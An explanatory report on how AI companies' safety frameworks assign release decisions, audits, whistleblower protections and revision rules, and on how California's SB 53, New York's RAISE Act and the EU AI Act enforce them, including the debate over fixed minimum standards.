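Banks and nuclear operators usually separate the people who assess risk from the people who profit from taking it. Most AI frameworks have no equivalent. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on whether they have an executive risk officer, and only Anthropic scored above 25 percent.

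The table combines the Future of Life Institute's findings with those of Stelling and colleagues and the text of Anthropic's policy.

| Company | Who makes the final decision | Who else could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and a separate oversight trust, if comparisons with competitors play a major role |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, which can override its Safety Advisory Group | A board committee, which can reverse a decision |
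| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Unclear |
| Meta | Company leadership | The framework gives the board no power over releases |
| xAI | Not defined | No advisory, audit or oversight body |

The xAI row describes its August 2025 framework, which the company has since replaced.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions", which seems to give the officer a veto over releases. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, and it doesn't protect the officer from being fired for refusing approval, so the veto is weaker than it appears.

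OpenAI's framework allows leadership to "make decisions without the SAG's participation", so the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can't block a decision. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the group. The board committee has more power, but a release doesn't need its prior approval, so its members have to step in to stop one.

Google DeepMind has become harder to assess. Version 2.0 of its framework named three internal councils that could help review a model, and version 3.0 replaced their names with the phrase in the table. The Institute couldn't tell which body, if any, could halt a release independently of the company's executives.

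Two less prominent developers have clearer written rules. Naver's framework gives the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee, and G42 has a governance board that includes its heads of responsible AI and technology risk. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies with less capable models may find such promises easier to make. Naver's board may never have had to reject a model worth billions.

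### Auditors and reviewers

G42 promises "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework". In its August 2025 framework, xAI promised only to review its own adherence regularly. G42's audits are useful, but they wouldn't stop a release between audits.

Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the two required people approved a risk report without assessing whether the approval was justified.

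A second kind of review does cover the substance. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and outside experts may assess its reasoning and conclusions. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the oversight trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has been able to request a review and approve the reviewers. Reviewers can publish anything except confidential information. This is progress, because when Stelling and colleagues did their scoring, none of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

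But a review is mandatory only if the trust asks for one or if the report both covers a model past the research-automation threshold and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Since the reports aren't tied to individual launches, a model could be on sale for months before a critical review came out.

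Internal audit, by employees independent of the people they check, is rarer still. Seven companies scored zero for it, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft scored highest, with 50 percent, for placing its framework under "independent internal audit", though it's unclear whether the auditors test the safeguards or just the paperwork. An audit constrains a release only indirectly, by making the other clauses riskier to break, so its value depends on whether those clauses forbid anything.

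### Staff reports and changes to the text

Employees are often the only people who know that a team skipped a test. Anthropic promises to "protect reporters from retaliation", to give staff more than one person to report to, and to update the board on such reports every quarter. It also promises not to use contracts that stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's framework mentions a whistleblowing policy, but Stelling and colleagues found no promise against retaliation in the framework itself. Eight companies scored 10 percent or less on this.

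Staff also need to see enough to notice a problem. Anthropic used to share its full risk reports with all employees who had regular clearance. Version 3.4 requires it to share them with at least 200 people, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some material has become too sensitive to share widely as the company grows. That is plausible, but the change leaves fewer people who could spot a mistake in the redacted parts.

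A public record of changes matters because a company that can quietly delete a clause isn't bound by it. Anthropic must publish each new version of its policy "prior to or on its effective date" and list what changed. Its board must approve each change after consulting the trust. These rules forbid secret revisions, but Anthropic could still change a clause and release a model on the same day. A notice period of even a few weeks would prevent that.

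xAI and Google DeepMind both weakened clauses without a clear explanation while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It had also promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some cases, and changed this to "we may notify". Google DeepMind had written that its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through further testing. The new text was that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". None of these changes affected the number of risks that either framework covered.

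### Penalties and the laws that impose them

These clauses set no penalty for a company that breaks them, so any fine has to come from a law. Anthropic promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when it confirms a breach, which could mean anything from a reminder to a dismissal.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | Due on January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
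| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories of the code submit a framework that meets its criteria |
| Who enforces it | The state's attorney general | The state's attorney general | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

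SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the law, the framework must describe the developer's thresholds, its safeguards, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. New York's law has nearly the same wording. Neither law sets the thresholds, so how much a developer must do depends on how much its framework promises.

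California's law also imposes duties that don't depend on the framework's wording. According to Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments before they deploy powerful new models, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish a justification within 30 days. That makes silent revisions like those at xAI and Google DeepMind riskier, though the law doesn't require a good justification.

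The European code sets stricter requirements for content. Signatories must set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and base the decision to proceed with a model on whether its risks are acceptable. They must also make people responsible for overseeing and checking this work, and give them enough money, staff and information. A framework that defines no decision-maker, like xAI's of August 2025, would have trouble meeting that requirement. Each company still chooses how much risk is acceptable, so it could meet the code's formal requirements with a threshold that is too high.

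Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets its legal duties under the act.

Gallagher objects that the American laws include no independent verification that a company followed its framework. The attorney general can investigate, but only after learning that something may be wrong, probably from a journalist, a watchdog or an employee. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex started this way. By early December 2026, no developer was publicly known to have paid a fine under any of these laws. This is weak evidence of compliance, because SB 53 had been in force for less than a year and the European Commission had only had enforcement powers since August.

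The fines differ greatly in size. Gallagher reports that Anthropic was approaching $20 billion in annual revenue in early 2026. At that rate, it took in $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation, about every 26 minutes. A fine of three percent of $20 billion would be $600 million. An American fine may still have consequences that the company cares about more than the money, such as lost customers and a public finding that it broke its word.

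### Anthropic's two documents

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. Gallagher argues that the company did this to minimise its legal commitments. At the time, Anthropic's voluntary policy still included its commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The compliance framework defined tiers of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them.

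The compliance framework is broader than the voluntary policy. Its March 2026 version covers cyberattacks and manipulation, which the voluntary policy doesn't track separately, and it applies to much smaller disasters. Each of its four risks has two tiers. The Future of Life Institute found that the framework also describes how Anthropic decides whether a model needs more safeguards, using sources such as monitoring after launch and rewards for people who report flaws. This is compatible with Gallagher's criticism, because a procedure for choosing safeguards doesn't commit Anthropic to any particular one. The framework mainly covers models released to the public, and Anthropic is still developing separate processes for some internal uses.

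Anthropic, by contrast, says its voluntary policy describes best practice "even when that goes beyond" the law. It also argues that SB 53 ensures developers' commitments to transparency "can't be abandoned quietly later". A footnote in the policy adds a practical reason for keeping the documents separate. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean threats to humanity's existence or the global order, while the law's threshold is far lower.

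This explains why Anthropic has two documents, but not why the compliance framework ties no specific safeguards to its tiers. Anthropic could have copied its rule on biological weapons filters into that framework. The commitment to pause, which Anthropic dropped two months after SB 53 took effect, was only in the voluntary policy, so the law did little to protect it.

The general worry is that legal liability makes companies promise less. Suppose a precise clause is worth $2 million to a company in goodwill, and the company sees a 30 percent chance that it will have to break it. If the fine is $1 million, the expected penalty is $300,000, so the clause is still worth publishing. If the fine is $600 million, the expected penalty is $180 million, so the company will leave the clause out. Larger fines make companies keep their promises, but also discourage them from making promises they might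 want to break, unless the law requires those promises.

By this reasoning, a $1 million fine is too small to explain Anthropic's decision. Gallagher argues both that the fine hardly deters anyone and that the law led Anthropic to commit to less. Both can be true only if Anthropic feared something other than the fine, which it may have. Lawyers tend to avoid unnecessary promises whatever the penalty, and a company known for safety would suffer more than most from an official finding that it broke a safety law.

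xAI's revisions are also consistent with the worry. Its numerical limits on lying and on dangerous answers were still in its framework when SB 53 took effect, and within six months it had removed them. But xAI was also adopting the European code's list of risks at the time, and it had already broken one of the limits, so it had other reasons to start again. Two companies can't establish a pattern. A better test would compare how the frameworks of companies covered by the law changed with those of companies outside it, but so few developers have frameworks that this may not be possible.

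### Fixed minimums or flexible standards

Writing for the Midas Project, Gallagher argues that if companies respond to liability by promising less, the law should set a minimum they can't go below. The independent audits that reformers favor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework is easy to follow. Gallagher therefore wants substantive standards as well as audits, and some barrier to weakening commitments when they become inconvenient.

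Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House AI adviser, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is a strength. He says the technology changes too quickly for legislators to know the best standards, so technologists should lead. Anthropic took a similar position in December 2025, asking for "flexible, lightweight requirements" that could change as experts reach agreement.

Anthropic's history gives some support to this view. Its first policy required tests every three months, and the company found that this led teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. It has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If legislators had put the first version into law, developers might have spent two years measuring the wrong thing. But the control that lets Anthropic revise flawed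 clauses also lets it revise clauses that are merely inconvenient. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the 2026 rewrite, Karnofsky notes that the company was always able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

Gallagher concedes Ball is probably right that politicians shouldn't write technical standards, and proposes that someone other than the companies write them. In American accounting, a nonprofit called the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules under SEC oversight. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed something similar for AI. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. These bodies might compete for customers by being lenient, so the government would have to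 check their results as well as license them.

The scores from Stelling and colleagues suggest which standards could become fixed first. A company that copied its peers' best practices could score 51 percent overall, but the figure varies widely between parts of a framework.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
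| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The gap is widest for governance, which includes risk officers, audits and protected reporting. Other industries have used these for decades, and at least one AI developer has already promised most of them, so companies would mainly have to adopt existing practices. For risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable, even the best practices combined score only 28 percent, probably because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

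A law could therefore fix the procedures now and leave most of the technical numbers open. It could require a named officer whom the chief executive can't dismiss for refusing a release, an outside review before launch, and thirty days' notice of any change to the framework. These requirements wouldn't go out of date as models improve. But as the chemical industry's certification showed, a company can follow every procedure and still set itself easy goals. Outside reviewers would therefore need the right to publish their opinion of the company's thresholds, as Anthropic's reviewers can.

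The American government has been moving the other way. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and it proposed no federal requirements for frameworks, verification or minimum standards. Anthropic has since argued that Congress shouldn't override state laws unless it passes a rigorous federal regime.

Anthropic has also moved closer to its critics on what that regime should contain. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that in June 2026 the company called for this power, mandatory testing, and published summaries of the results. Its voluntary policy now states that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. Anthropic and the Midas Project still disagree about what a company should promise until that outside review exists.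 Gallagher wants commitments that are hard to weaken, while Anthropic is unwilling to bind itself to standards that its competitors can ignore.
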